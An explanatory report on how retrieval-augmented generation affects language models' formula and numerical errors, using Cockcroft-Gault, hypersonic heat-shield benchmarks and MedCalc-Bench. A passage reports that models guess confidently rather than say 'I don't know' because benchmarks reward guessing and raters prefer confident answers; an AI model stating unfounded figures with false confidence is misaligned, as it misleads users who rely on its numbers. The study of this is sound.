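# Does retrieving technical documents stop language models from inventing equations and getting numbers wrong?

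## How a technical answer goes wrong, and which part retrieval can repair

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue a piece of writing, one fragment at a time. When asked for the heat load on a wing or the dose of a drug, it produces the formula, the numbers and the result the same way it produces any other text, without looking anything up. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first searches a document collection, called the knowledge base, for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt (the text it receives). Companies already use RAG widely, hoping to tie answers to documents and reduce made-up content.

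When answering a technical question, a model using RAG can copy an equation perfectly from a handbook and then put the wrong number into it. People tend to expect RAG to prevent both invented equations and wrong numbers, but it can prevent one without preventing the other.

### Why a wrong equation reads so smoothly

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, so seeing a million of them doesn't help it with the next person's. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that the rate at which a model writes false statements is, roughly, at least twice its error rate on the easier task of sorting valid statements from false ones. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has finished only its first phase of training should invent at least 20% of birthdays. The bound assumes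 that the model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy. A program that looked answers up in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would escape the bound and make no such errors.

Empirical formulas contain many arbitrary values that have to be memorized. A physics student who forgets the expression for kinetic energy can rederive it, but nobody can rederive a coefficient that someone fitted to one set of measurements. A model working from memory will therefore probably produce an equation with the right general shape, which does follow a pattern, but with a wrong constant or a missing factor. The equation will look correct to anyone who doesn't already know it.

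This gets worse when the topic is rare. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, from huge fields down to topics with fewer than 50 publications, and checked over 8,900 of the results. Accuracy rose with the logarithms of model size and topic frequency, following an S-shaped curve. These two factors explained 60% of the variance among the 16 models in the main fit. The study tested references rather than equations, but both have to be exactly right to be useful. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models respond to concepts that don't exist much as they do to rare ones.

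A model that fails to recall a fact may still have stored it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Given the text that originally preceded each fact, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95–98% of them. On plain questions, without reasoning first, the same models failed on 25–33%, under a strict standard that counted a fact only if the model could handle four wordings, two of them in reverse. Letting models reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't produce directly. This is mildly encouraging for retrieval, since a textbook passage might provide the context a model needs to recall a stored formula. It also suggests that a strong model with time to reason will need the textbook less often.

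According to Kalai and colleagues, models guess at an equation instead of writing "I don't know" because of how they are graded. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can only help the score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave abstention no credit. The people whose ratings steer later training also often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so a confident tone is poor evidence that the constant is right.

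### One calculation, five results

The Cockcroft-Gault equation estimates creatinine clearance, a measure of how fast the kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood. *Creatinine clearance rate predicts all-cause and cardiovascular mortality in patients with MASLD* gives it in this form:

clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight (kg) ÷ (72 × creatinine (mg/dL)), times 0.85 for women

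The factor of 0.85 is a "birthday" in the sense defined above. According to *Glomerular Filtration Rate Assessment in Children*, the equation comes from a 1973 study of 249 men, and its result is multiplied by 0.85 for women because they produce 15% less creatinine.

For a 60-year-old woman who weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, (140 − 60) × 72 is 5,760. Dividing by 72 gives 80, and multiplying by 0.85 gives 68 mL/min.

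| What happens | Result (mL/min) | Class of error |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes right | 68 | none |
| The model leaves out the 0.85 | 80 | formula |
| The laboratory reports 88.4 micromol/L, the same concentration as 1.0 mg/dL, and the model takes it as 88.4 mg/dL | 0.77 | value (unit) |
| The model takes an old result of 1.4 mg/dL from the patient's notes | 49 | value |
| The model multiplies 80 by 72 and gets 5,670 | 67 | arithmetic |

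A formula error is an invented equation, a distorted one, or a real one that doesn't apply to the case. A value error is a wrong number or unit in the formula, usually from misreading the question or the document. If only the unit is wrong, it is called a unit error. An arithmetic error is a wrong result from the right formula and values. The result of 0.77 looks the worst but is the least dangerous, because it would mean the kidneys had almost stopped working, and a doctor would question it. The result of 80 is 18% too high but looks healthy.

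Whether a real formula applies can depend on what the answer is for. *Renal Dose Adjustment in European Primary Care* notes that the Cockcroft-Gault equation is no longer recommended for routine estimates of kidney function but is still used in drug labelling.

The classes overlap in practice. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) sorts clinical calculation errors into eight types. The forgotten 0.85 falls under a separate type for skipped adjustments for sex, age and similar factors, but mistaking micromoles for milligrams is listed under both misread values and failed unit conversions.

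### From a page to a prompt

In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a RAG pipeline typical of those in industry. With document preparation added, its steps are as follows.

1. Conversion. Software turns the documents into plain text. Equations are more fragile here than prose, since a fraction bar or a superscript carries its meaning by its position on the page.
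2. Splitting. Software cuts the text into chunks, by length, sentence or heading. A badly placed cut can leave the Cockcroft-Gault equation in one chunk and the sentence about women in the next.
3. Indexing. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, such that chunks with similar meanings get similar lists. Many systems also keep an ordinary keyword index.
4. Searching. The retriever compares the question with the index and returns the best few chunks, the top *k*. Keyword search is fast but misses paraphrases, which embeddings handle better. Hybrids of the two often beat either alone, according to the survey by Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*. Some systems first rewrite the question, because a request about "kidney function" may share few words with a page headed "Cockcroft-Gault".
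5. Reranking. A further model reorders the candidates, and the weakest drop out.
6. Answering. The software pastes the surviving chunks into the prompt beside the question. The model writes its answer from the chunks, from memory, or from some mixture of the two.

The first five steps only deliver text. None of them substitutes numbers or multiplies, which largely determines which mistakes in the table a retrieved formula could prevent. It could prevent the missing 0.85 if the model had forgotten the factor and the chunk contains it. (If the model writes out the whole equation but misses that the patient is a woman, the result is also 80, but the formula won't help because the error is a misreading.) A good passage could help with the unit error by stating that creatinine goes in as mg/dL, but the model would still have to detect the mismatch and convert. A retrieved formula couldn't prevent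 the errors from the old blood test or the slip in multiplication. Wang and colleagues found much the same pattern on clinical formulas, where retrieval removed most of the formula errors but a far smaller share of the misread values. Li and colleagues make a similar distinction across the whole field, with retrieval as the remedy for missing knowledge and better reasoning as the remedy for faulty inference.

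Retrieval can also add errors. Cockcroft-Gault has a second standard form, for creatinine in micromol/L, with 0.814 in place of the 72. If the retriever returns that version and the model inserts 1.0, the value in mg/dL, the patient's clearance comes out at about 6,000 mL/min, even though the formula and the blood test are both correct. *FAITH* (2026) uses the term "misleading override" for the wider problem, in which retrieved text leads a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

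Leung and colleagues sort such failures into 16 types across splitting, retrieval, reranking and answering. The last, numerical error, covers wrong calculations and misreported figures. In their example, the documents show a company cutting its liabilities by $30 million, but the model adds two figures from the context and reports $50 million. On 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine, the first version of the pipeline gave 832 wrong answers. After Leung and colleagues split the documents at sentence boundaries and passed more chunks to the model, the total fell to 534. Missed retrievals dropped from 229 to 122, while numerical errors went from 16 to 19. An automatic classifier assigned the error types and matched human labels only 40% of the time, so the increase of three is not meaningful. One would expect numerical errors not to fall, since neither change altered the step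 where they occur.

### The ceiling

Suppose, with invented but plausible figures, that a model working from memory gets the formula right 60% of the time, the values 90% and the arithmetic 90%. If the steps fail independently, it answers correctly 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 49%, of the time. A retriever that raises the formula step to 95% brings this to 77%. Even a flawless retriever brings it only to 81%, because the model still makes errors in values and arithmetic. The formula is wrong in 78% of the incorrect answers from memory, but in only 22% of those with the 95% retriever, so further improvements to retrieval would address the smaller share of the remaining errors.

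The 81% figure assumes that the three kinds of error are independent. Without that assumption, the same three percentages allow anything from 40% right answers, if no two errors fall on the same question, to 60%, if values and arithmetic fail only where the formula was already wrong. With a perfect formula, the range is 80–90%. A retriever therefore can't get this model past 90% unless it also improves the reading of values or the arithmetic.

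Wang and colleagues avoid assuming that the steps are independent by measuring what they call conditional correctness, which is how often a step is right among the answers in which every earlier step was right. Multiplying these rates gives the exact share of answers that are right at every step. But rates measured without retrieval may not hold once it is added. Questions whose formulas the model forgets are probably harder in other ways too, so the answers that retrieval corrects at the first step may fail more often than usual at the next. On the other hand, a retrieved passage that lists the variables and their units could make the values easier to get right. Only an experiment can show which effect is larger.

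Even with perfect retrieval, a model is less likely to reach the right answer when a problem takes more steps. If each of N steps has an independent error rate ε, the chance of making no errors is (1 − ε)^N, as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sets out. *Less Is More* (2026) gives a typical case, in which 90% accuracy per step over about five steps leaves roughly 59%. If an engineering problem needs three formulas in a row, each with the rates above, the model gets 11% of answers right from memory and 53% with perfect retrieval, which still leaves nearly half wrong.

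The same law also means that raising per-step accuracy can let a model complete many more steps before it is likely to fail. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate that the probability of success falls to *s* after ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps, where *p* is the per-step accuracy. A model that is 90% accurate per step drops below a 50% chance of success at the seventh step, while one that is 99% accurate does so at the sixty-ninth.

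Real chains don't follow the law very closely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a table of numbers and told them at each turn which one to add to a running total, so mistakes couldn't come from gaps in knowledge or poor planning. When Qwen3-32B answered without written reasoning, its accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the first step to below 50% within 15 turns, partly because models made more mistakes once their own earlier mistakes were in the context. Models that reason before answering mostly avoided this effect, and in a related test Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go.

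In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models complete arithmetic procedures in the prompt. Average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. If the models had the same chance of error at every step, the 5-step result would imply an accuracy of about 0.015% at 95 steps. Averaging must explain part of the gap, since strong models still succeed on procedures long enough to defeat weak ones. In many of the failures, models stopped early or gave no answer rather than miscalculating.

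Repeating the question and taking the majority answer helps only with some errors. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) separates slips, which vary from one attempt to the next, from gaps in knowledge, which recur. A vote among ten answers will probably correct a bad multiplication, but it won't restore a factor of 0.85 that all ten leave out. A retrieved page that includes the factor can supply it.

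### Faithful and correct

An answer is faithful if the documents support it, and correct if it is true. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) labels the two separately, which gives four combinations, and all four can occur in the example of the 60-year-old woman. Suppose the handbook misprints 0.85 as 0.58. A model that uses the misprint reports 46 mL/min, which is faithful but incorrect, while one that ignores the page and uses 0.85 from memory reports 68 mL/min, which is unfaithful but correct. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found a similar problem, wrong coefficients in the reference code of a widely used clinical benchmark. *Orbit AI* (2026) points out that a model can also be faithful without being correct by reporting that evidence is missing and leaving an answerable question unanswered.

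Retrieval directly encourages answers that are faithful to the retrieved documents. It makes them correct only to the extent that the documents are right, the passage fits the case and the model does the rest of the work properly. A high faithfulness score for a RAG product is therefore weak evidence that its numbers are right. The answer of 0.77 mL/min, for example, uses the equation exactly as the handbook prints it.

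### Telling the errors apart

A single accuracy figure can't show which step failed, so researchers change one step at a time. In a supplied-formula test, which Krohn-Grimberghe calls open-book prompting, they put the correct formula into the prompt. Retrieval then cannot fail, so any remaining error comes from the values, the arithmetic or the use of the formula. The improvement over answering from memory estimates the most that retrieving formulas could help, though a real retriever may also find other useful material, such as worked examples.

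Code execution removes arithmetic errors. The model writes a short program and a computer runs it, so 80 times 72 is always 5,760. But the computer will also run a program with the wrong formula, such as one that divides by 72 × 88.4, and a weak model may fail to write a program that runs. In the invented case above, perfect arithmetic alone would raise accuracy from 49% to 54%, a perfect formula alone to 81%, and the two together to 90%. The remaining errors would come from misreading values.

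When there are thousands of answers to grade, another language model, called a model judge, usually grades them. In the standard setup that *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes, the judge receives the question, a reference answer and the candidate answer, and returns a verdict, but what it has already learned can interfere with its use of the reference. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges tend to give credit to wrong answers when they have no reference, and gaps in a reference carry over into their verdicts.

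Automatic judges are better at detecting wrong answers than at identifying what went wrong. When Leung and colleagues checked 406 answers that their judge had marked wrong, 93% really were wrong, though this check did not measure how many errors the judge had missed. The judge's labels for which stage of the pipeline was to blame matched the human labels only 58% of the time. Wang and colleagues got better results by having the judge check each step against reference material. On 46 clinical questions, their judge agreed with experts on the formula step 90% of the time, more often than the experts agreed with one another (85%). It agreed with experts on reading values 78% of the time, below the experts' 85%. This weakness matters because reading values is the most important step once the model has the right formula and a computer does the arithmetic.

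## Hypersonic heat-shield calculations with retrieved equations

Hypersonic flight generally means Mach 5 (five times the speed of sound) or faster. According to Embry-Riddle's *Hypersonic Flight Vehicles*, a university textbook chapter, aluminium and titanium can't withstand the heating at these speeds without protection. Engineers therefore cover the vehicle with a thermal protection system, or heat shield. Before running simulations, they estimate pressures and heat loads by hand, using formulas that each hold only for certain speeds, shapes and temperatures. A language model can reproduce a real equation correctly and still make a formula error by applying it at a speed where it doesn't hold.

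*TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) tests such calculations with 420 problems from John Anderson's graduate textbook *Hypersonic and High-Temperature Gas Dynamics*. The researchers kept only problems that an engineer could solve with closed-form formulas and discarded thousands of others, many of them garbled when the text was extracted. In one typical problem, air at 226.5 K flows over a flat plate at Mach 8, and the model must calculate the thickness of the boundary layer (the slowed air next to the surface) one metre from the front edge. Other problems require a derivation or a comparison.

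The problems fall into four levels. Level 1 (170 problems) requires one substitution into a formula, and level 2 (120) requires two to four intermediate results. Level 3 (80) combines several areas of physics, such as shock waves and chemistry. Level 4 (50) requires repeated or coupled calculations.

### What the score measures

Zheng and colleagues grade the final number and the working separately. A number within 1% of the reference counts as exact, and one within 10% as acceptable. For the working, a model judge (Gemini 3 Pro) compares the answer with a reference solution and gives 0, 1 or 2 marks on each of eight dimensions. Two marks earn a dimension's full weight, and one mark earns half.

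| Dimension | Weight |
|---|---|
| Choice of formula | 20 |
| Reading of the given values | 15 |
| Units | 15 |
| Arithmetic and algebra | 15 |
| Physical plausibility | 10 |
| Interpretation of the result | 10 |
| Clarity of presentation | 10 |
| Stated assumptions | 5 |

A model's headline score is its average out of 100 across the problems, so a score of 80 does not mean 80% of its answers are right. The first four rows cover everything needed to reach the right number but are worth only 65 points. The other 35 are for plausibility and explanation.

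GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, scored 87.9 without help. Its number was exact on 52% of problems and acceptable on another 29%. MiniMax-M2.5, near the bottom, scored 13.0 and got no exact answers. GPT-5.2 averaged 93 on Newtonian theory, a widely published way of estimating pressure, but only 12 on viscous interaction, the specialist topic of how the boundary layer disturbs the flow outside it. This fits the reference-recall study in the previous section, in which accuracy fell as topics became rarer.

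For most models, 11–14% of answers had an exact or acceptable number but scored below 70 for the working. Zheng and colleagues call this "right answer, wrong reasoning". Among answers with exact or acceptable numbers, the share was 16% for GPT-5.2, 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 40% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The cut-off of 70 is a rough way to find wrong formulas. A flawless calculation with no explanation could score 65 and count as wrong reasoning, while a well-presented answer with the wrong formula could in principle lose only the 20 points for that dimension and count as good reasoning. Right numbers certainly do sometimes come from wrong formulas, but the true rate could be lower or higher than 11–14%.

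### The right conclusion from the wrong theory

One level 1 problem is to prove the Mach number independence principle. According to NPTEL, an Indian programme of online engineering courses, quantities such as the pressure, lift and wave-drag coefficients hardly depend on the Mach number once it is large enough. (The pressure coefficient is the rise in pressure at the surface, divided by half the air's density times its speed squared.) A valid proof starts from the equations for an oblique shock wave, the slanted jump in pressure that forms ahead of a wedge, and lets the Mach number grow.

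GPT-5.2 instead started from linearized supersonic theory, which assumes the vehicle barely disturbs the air and is valid up to about Mach 3. It stretched the coordinates by a factor of √(M² − 1), where M is the Mach number. This removed M from the flow equation, so GPT-5.2 concluded that the pressure coefficient doesn't depend on M. The judge gave the choice of formula 0 out of 2 and the whole answer 20 out of 100. GLM-5, which used hypersonic theory, scored 100. Both conclusions were correct, so a grader that read only the conclusions would have missed GPT-5.2's error.

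The proof fails because the stretching also changes the slope of the surface. M disappears from the flow equation but reappears in the condition that air must follow the surface, and therefore in the pressure. Mason's lecture slides, *Some Hypersonic Aerodynamics*, give both pressure rules. With θ as the angle between the surface and the oncoming air, in radians, the pressure coefficient is 2θ/√(M² − 1) under the linearized rule and 2 sin²θ under the hypersonic (Newtonian) rule. At high speed, the linearized value roughly halves each time the Mach number doubles, so the theory GPT-5.2 chose contradicts the principle it was supposed to prove.

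The next table shows the results of both rules for a wedge whose surface is at 10° to the flow. The last column gives the solution to the oblique-shock equations, assuming air has constant specific heats.

| Mach number | Linearized supersonic rule | Newtonian rule | Oblique-shock equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.202 | 0.060 | 0.252 |
| 5 | 0.071 | 0.060 | 0.117 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.087 |
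| 20 | 0.017 | 0.060 | 0.076 |

The linearized rule is 20% too low at Mach 2 and 77% too low at Mach 20. The Newtonian rule becomes more accurate as speed increases, going from 76% too low at Mach 2 to 21% too low at Mach 20. The oblique-shock values level off towards 0.072, as the independence principle predicts.

The two rules agree at about Mach 5.9, where both give 0.060. If a textbook problem used the Newtonian rule at that speed, a model using the linearized rule would still get the right number. On the same problem at Mach 10, its answer would be 42% below the reference. A model could also give the right number with a wrong formula if two errors cancelled or if it remembered the answer.

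The choice of rule mattered in designing the vertical tail of the X-15 rocket plane, according to Virginia Tech's course notes *Hypersonic Aerodynamics* (2016). Under the linearized rule, the tail's ability to keep the aircraft pointing forwards vanishes as the Mach number rises, whereas under the Newtonian rule a thick wedge-shaped tail keeps working at any hypersonic speed. Tests confirmed the Newtonian prediction, and the notes credit the wedge tail with saving the X-15 program. They also describe a standard computer program that offers a list of pressure rules, and remark that the user "has to be wise enough" to choose among them.

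### Storing an equation with its conditions of validity

A retriever that returns only an equation leaves that choice to the model. RAG-EQ, the system Zheng and colleagues built, also supplies information to guide the choice. Its knowledge base holds 847 equations, correlations and physical limits from Anderson's textbook and two other references. Each entry contains the equation, the area of physics, the flow regime (for example, Mach numbers above 5), other conditions under which the equation is valid, and a note on what goes wrong when it is misapplied.

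The search combines keywords with embeddings. It also extracts details of the regime from the problem, such as Mach number, temperature range and surface type, and favours equations that match them. This should help when two equations are described in mostly the same words, as the two pressure rules are. The software then puts the best matches at the top of the prompt as a reference sheet, with instructions for the model to choose an equation from it and justify the choice against the stated conditions.

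The conditions have to be fairly detailed to be useful. In the wedge example at Mach 5, neither simple rule is close, and the Newtonian one is 48% too low. If an entry recommended the Newtonian rule for "Mach 5 and above", a model that followed it correctly would still get a bad number. According to Embry-Riddle's chapter, the rule works best on blunt bodies and steeply inclined surfaces and is less accurate on slender ones. A good entry would therefore need to mention shape as well as speed.

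A small specialist collection also keeps out equations from other fields. One level 4 problem concerns gas entering the flow through the wall, as happens when a heat shield burns away. The answer is a mass balance, in which the gas density at the wall times its outward speed equals the mass injected per unit area. Claude Opus 4.5 interpreted "injection" as a rocket's fuel injector and used an equation for flow through its openings. GLM-5 responded to "porous wall" by deriving Darcy's law, which describes groundwater flow. An ordinary search of the whole engineering literature might well return either equation for those words, but a search of a collection drawn from three works on hypersonic flow is much less likely to do so.

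### Results by model

Zheng and colleagues tested RAG-EQ on six models. Hallucination-class errors, in which a model invents formulas, constants or laws or takes them from an unrelated field, fell by 38% to 71%.

| Model | Score without retrieval | Score with RAG-EQ | Gain | Fall in hallucination-class errors | Share of missing points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 | 90.2 | 2.4 | 38% | 19% |
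| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79.2 | 84.1 | 4.9 | 44% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8 | 83.6 | 5.8 | 52% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8 | 79.4 | 7.6 | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.2 | 57.3 | 15.2 | 71% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 68% | 18% |

The weak models gained the most points, but they also had the most room to improve. The last column, calculated from the published scores, divides each gain by 100 minus the original score. By that measure the six models benefited about equally, each gaining between 18% and 27% of the points it had originally missed. MiniMax-M2.5 stayed below 30 even with the retrieved equations, so its main problem was probably not a lack of formulas.

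A large fall in hallucinations can produce only a modest gain because hallucinations made up about 14% of the errors that the judge labelled across all models. The most common error was choosing the wrong formula, at about 18%. Zheng and colleagues report that these errors also fell "substantially" with retrieval, but they give no figure.

Zheng and colleagues report that the remaining errors were mostly misread values and bad arithmetic, which RAG-EQ doesn't address. They also found that RAG-EQ helped only partially when a problem needed an intermediate expression missing from the knowledge base. We would expect this pattern from the ceiling calculation in the previous section.

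For RAG-EQ, the paper reports only the headline score and the fall in hallucinations, not how many final numbers became correct. A model could score higher by inventing fewer equations and explaining itself better, without getting many more numbers right. These results are therefore much better evidence about invented equations than about wrong numbers.

### A one-page formula sheet and a calculator

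Two simpler experiments do report the share of exact answers. In one, the prompt included a single page with the 20 formulas the benchmark used most often. This comes close to a supplied-formula test, although the model still had to pick the right formula. In the other, the model wrote out its calculation and a computer did the arithmetic.

| Model and condition | Gain in score | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|
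| GPT-5.2, no help | – | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.2, calculator | 2.1 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.2, formula sheet | 2.3 | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no help | – | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, calculator | 2.7 | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, formula sheet | 5.0 | 40.5% |

For GPT-5.2, the single page of formulas raised the score by 2.3 points, almost as much as the 2.4 points from the full system of 847 equations and a regime-aware search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained more from the full system, 7.6 points against 5.0 from the page. A strong model that can already produce most of the formulas may not need an elaborate retriever. However, the comparison favors the page, because Zheng and colleagues picked its formulas by counting how often the test problems required them, which an engineer with a new problem can't do.

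Zheng and colleagues conclude from the small gains with the calculator that arithmetic explains little of the shortfall. That conclusion is partly a result of the scoring, because arithmetic is worth at most 15 points and GPT-5.2 was already losing only about one of them. But the calculator raised GPT-5.2's share of exact answers by 4.7 percentage points, while the formula sheet raised it by only 2.4. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gains were 4.8 percentage points with the calculator and 7.2 with the formula sheet. GPT-5.2, the stronger model, may have gained less from the formula sheet because it already knew more formulas.

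These differences may come from very few problems. All six percentages match whole numbers out of 42, and GPT-5.2's baseline differs slightly from its 51.9% on the full set. If the experiment did use 42 problems, the calculator gave GPT-5.2 two more exact answers and the formula sheet gave it one more. These gains are too small to show which helped more.

### How much of the gain comes from the equations

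RAG-EQ supplies equations and also tells the model to justify its choice, and that instruction alone could raise the score. Zheng and colleagues tested something similar in a separate experiment without retrieval. They gave models a seven-step procedure: identify the flow regime, justify the formula, list the values, check the units, calculate, check that the result is plausible, and interpret it.

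This prompt alone raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 7.2 points, nearly as much as RAG-EQ did. Its mark for choosing formulas rose only from 1.62 to 1.64 out of 2, and its mark for arithmetic only from 1.55 to 1.58. Nearly 80% of the gain came from plausibility, stated assumptions and interpretation.

Zheng and colleagues also ran RAG-EQ together with the seven-step prompt. The combination scored about 4 points higher than the prompt alone for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 for Gemini 3 Flash. RAG-EQ by itself raised their scores by 8, 5 and 15 points. Roughly 40–60% of the apparent benefit of retrieval therefore remains when the model is already told to check and explain its work, which gives a rough estimate of what the equations added beyond better explanation.

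Another concern is that Anderson's textbook supplied both the problems and part of the knowledge base. The collection probably contains most of the equations needed, often in the same form and notation as the reference solutions. This makes RAG-EQ a good test of what a model does when the right page exists and is easy to find. Someone designing a real heat shield may need a correlation from a report that isn't in the collection, or may find two sources with different coefficients. Zheng and colleagues say the gains may not carry over to other problems. They don't report how often the search returned the right equation, so it is unclear whether the failures came from the retriever or the model.

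The judge is another source of uncertainty. Zheng and colleagues compared it with a human expert on 62 answers and estimate a systematic error of 3–5 points in the headline scores. That is more than GPT-5.2's gain of 2.4 points and about as large as DeepSeek-V3.1's gain of 4.9. They argue that gains are more reliable than absolute scores, which would be true if the judge's error were the same with and without retrieval. But they also say that model judges tend to give higher scores to well-organized answers, and a prompt that asks for a justified choice of equation probably makes answers better organized. The gain for GPT-5.2 is too small to rely on, but the gains of about 15 points for the two weakest models are harder to explain by judging error alone.

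The fall in hallucinations is also uncertain because the judge often reached its length limit before finishing its report, and the software could then recover only the overall score. This happened on 160 of 400 answers from GPT-5.2 and 190 of 410 from Claude Opus 4.5. Such answers often had no error labels, even when the score was low. If the judge was cut off more often in the retrieval runs, recorded hallucinations would fall without any change in the answers. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the judge was cut off in those runs. Recorded hallucinations fell sharply for all six models, so some of the fall is probably real, but the exact percentages don't deserve much confidence.

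Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. Zheng and colleagues say they measured the gains from retrieval on a held-out part of the benchmark, yet the baselines for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.1 match those models' scores on all 420 problems to two decimal places. The "before" and "after" scores may therefore come from different sets of problems. For Gemini 3 Flash, the marks on the eight dimensions imply an average of 59 on the answers the judge fully reported. Even if every truncated answer had scored zero, the overall average would be 46, above the published 42. This discrepancy matters because Gemini 3 Flash has one of the two largest gains.

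### Harder problems and longer tasks

Even with perfect retrieval, models should get more answers wrong on problems with many steps than on problems with few, for the reasons given in the previous section. Zheng and colleagues could have tested this with TPS-CalcBench, but they report the gains from RAG-EQ only by model, not by difficulty level.

The levels are also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Without retrieval, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 81.8 on level 1 to 58.4 on level 4, as expected. But GPT-5.2 fell from 93.5 on level 1 to 77.4 on level 3, then rose to 98.0 on level 4, and GPT-5.1 also did best on level 4, with 95.0. Zheng and colleagues examined the answers and traced part of this to a group of level 4 problems that asked for derivations, on which the GPT models wrote well-structured arguments and consistently earned high marks. Level 4 therefore partly measures how well a model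 presents a derivation, and it has only 50 problems.

*AeroTherm-GPT* (Qiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from the same university, tested models on longer tasks. Its roughly 2,500 heat-shield tasks included writing programs that simulate how heat spreads through a slab of material. Adding retrieved documents and worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's compliance with rules on units and physics from 67.8% to 80.7%, but raised its compliance with numerical rules only from 31.7% to 37.9%.

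One of those numerical rules shows why a retrieved formula might not be enough. The simulation divides the slab into small cells and moves forward in short time steps. To stay stable, it has to keep the following quantity at or below one half:

conductivity × time step ÷ (density × heat capacity × cell width²)

An explicit simulation of one-dimensional heat conduction is stable only if the Fourier number, conductivity × time step / (density × heat capacity × cell width²), is at most 0.5. For a slab with a conductivity of 1 W/(m·K), a density of 1,000 kg/m³, a heat capacity of 1,000 J/(kg·K) and cells 1 mm wide, this number equals the time step in seconds, so the longest stable step is 0.5 s. If the data sheet lists the heat capacity as 1 kJ/(kg·K) and the language model enters 1 without converting to joules, a 0.5 s step gives a Fourier number of 500 instead of 0.5, and the simulation becomes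 unstable. A retrieved page can supply this limit, but the model still has to convert the heat capacity and choose the time step.

Qiao and colleagues describe running the numerical checks only after a program passes the checks on units and physics. If the published rates follow that sequence, GPT-4o passed the numerical checks in 47% of the cases that reached them, both with and without the retrieved documents and examples. The added material would then have helped more programs pass the early checks without raising the pass rate on the numerical ones. That reading is tentative, because 45.2% of the tasks with retrieval passed every check, which shouldn't be possible if only 37.9% passed the numerical ones. The experiment also added the documents and examples together, so it can't separate their effects.

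## Clinical calculators: separating the effect of retrieval from the effect of code

Retrieval supplies formulas and code execution does the arithmetic, so a test that switches each on and off separately can show which errors each one removes. The heat-shield experiments with a formula sheet and a calculator probably used 42 problems. Wang and colleagues tested 940 patient cases and graded each step of the solutions.

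### MedCalc-Bench

Doctors usually calculate a risk score by typing the patient's details into a website such as MDCalc, which applies the formula. *MEDCALC-BENCH* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) turns 55 of MDCalc's popular calculators into a test for language models. Of these, 36 are equations, such as Cockcroft-Gault, and 19 are scoring rules, which add up points for the criteria a patient meets. For example, the HEART score, used for chest pain, gives one point to a patient aged 45 to 64 and two to anyone older, with further points for findings such as an abnormal heart trace.

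Each of the 1,047 cases contains a patient note, a question, a reference answer and an explanation of how to reach it. The notes average over 500 words, and most come from published case reports and exam questions. For 21 of the calculators, Khandekar and colleagues found no suitable note and used invented ones. A model has to recall the formula or rule, find the right values in the note and do the calculation. A numerical answer from an equation counts as right if it is within 5% of the reference, while scores and dates must match exactly.

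GPT-4 got 21% of the cases right when it answered immediately and 38% when it wrote out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting). Adding a worked example for the same calculator raised this to 51%.

### Right answers with wrong working

Wang and colleagues first removed 108 faulty cases from the benchmark, which left 940. They dropped four calculators entirely. One of these asked for an answer in seconds, but its reference answers were in milliseconds. (Krohn-Grimberghe's later audit found more errors in the benchmark's formulas.)

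A model judge then checked the formula, the values, the arithmetic and the final answer in turn, and an answer counted as right only if it passed all four checks. GPT-4o scored 43.6% under this step-by-step grading, compared with 62.7% under the original rule, which was based only on the final answer.

One of their examples shows how a wrong formula can pass the original test. A patient with very high blood sugar has a measured sodium of 127 mmol/L and a glucose of 527 mg/dL. High blood sugar dilutes the sodium in the blood, so doctors correct the measured value upwards. The question asks for the Hillier equation:

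corrected sodium = measured sodium + 0.024 × (glucose − 100)

This gives 137.2. The model instead calculated 127 + 0.016 × 527, which is 135.4. It used the wrong coefficient and left out the subtraction of 100, but its answer was within 5% of the reference.

The 5% tolerance applies to the whole result, most of which is the sodium value copied from the note. The formula adds only about 10 of the 137. Any answer from 130.4 to 144.1 would pass, so any coefficient from 0.008 to 0.040 would pass if the rest of the equation were right.

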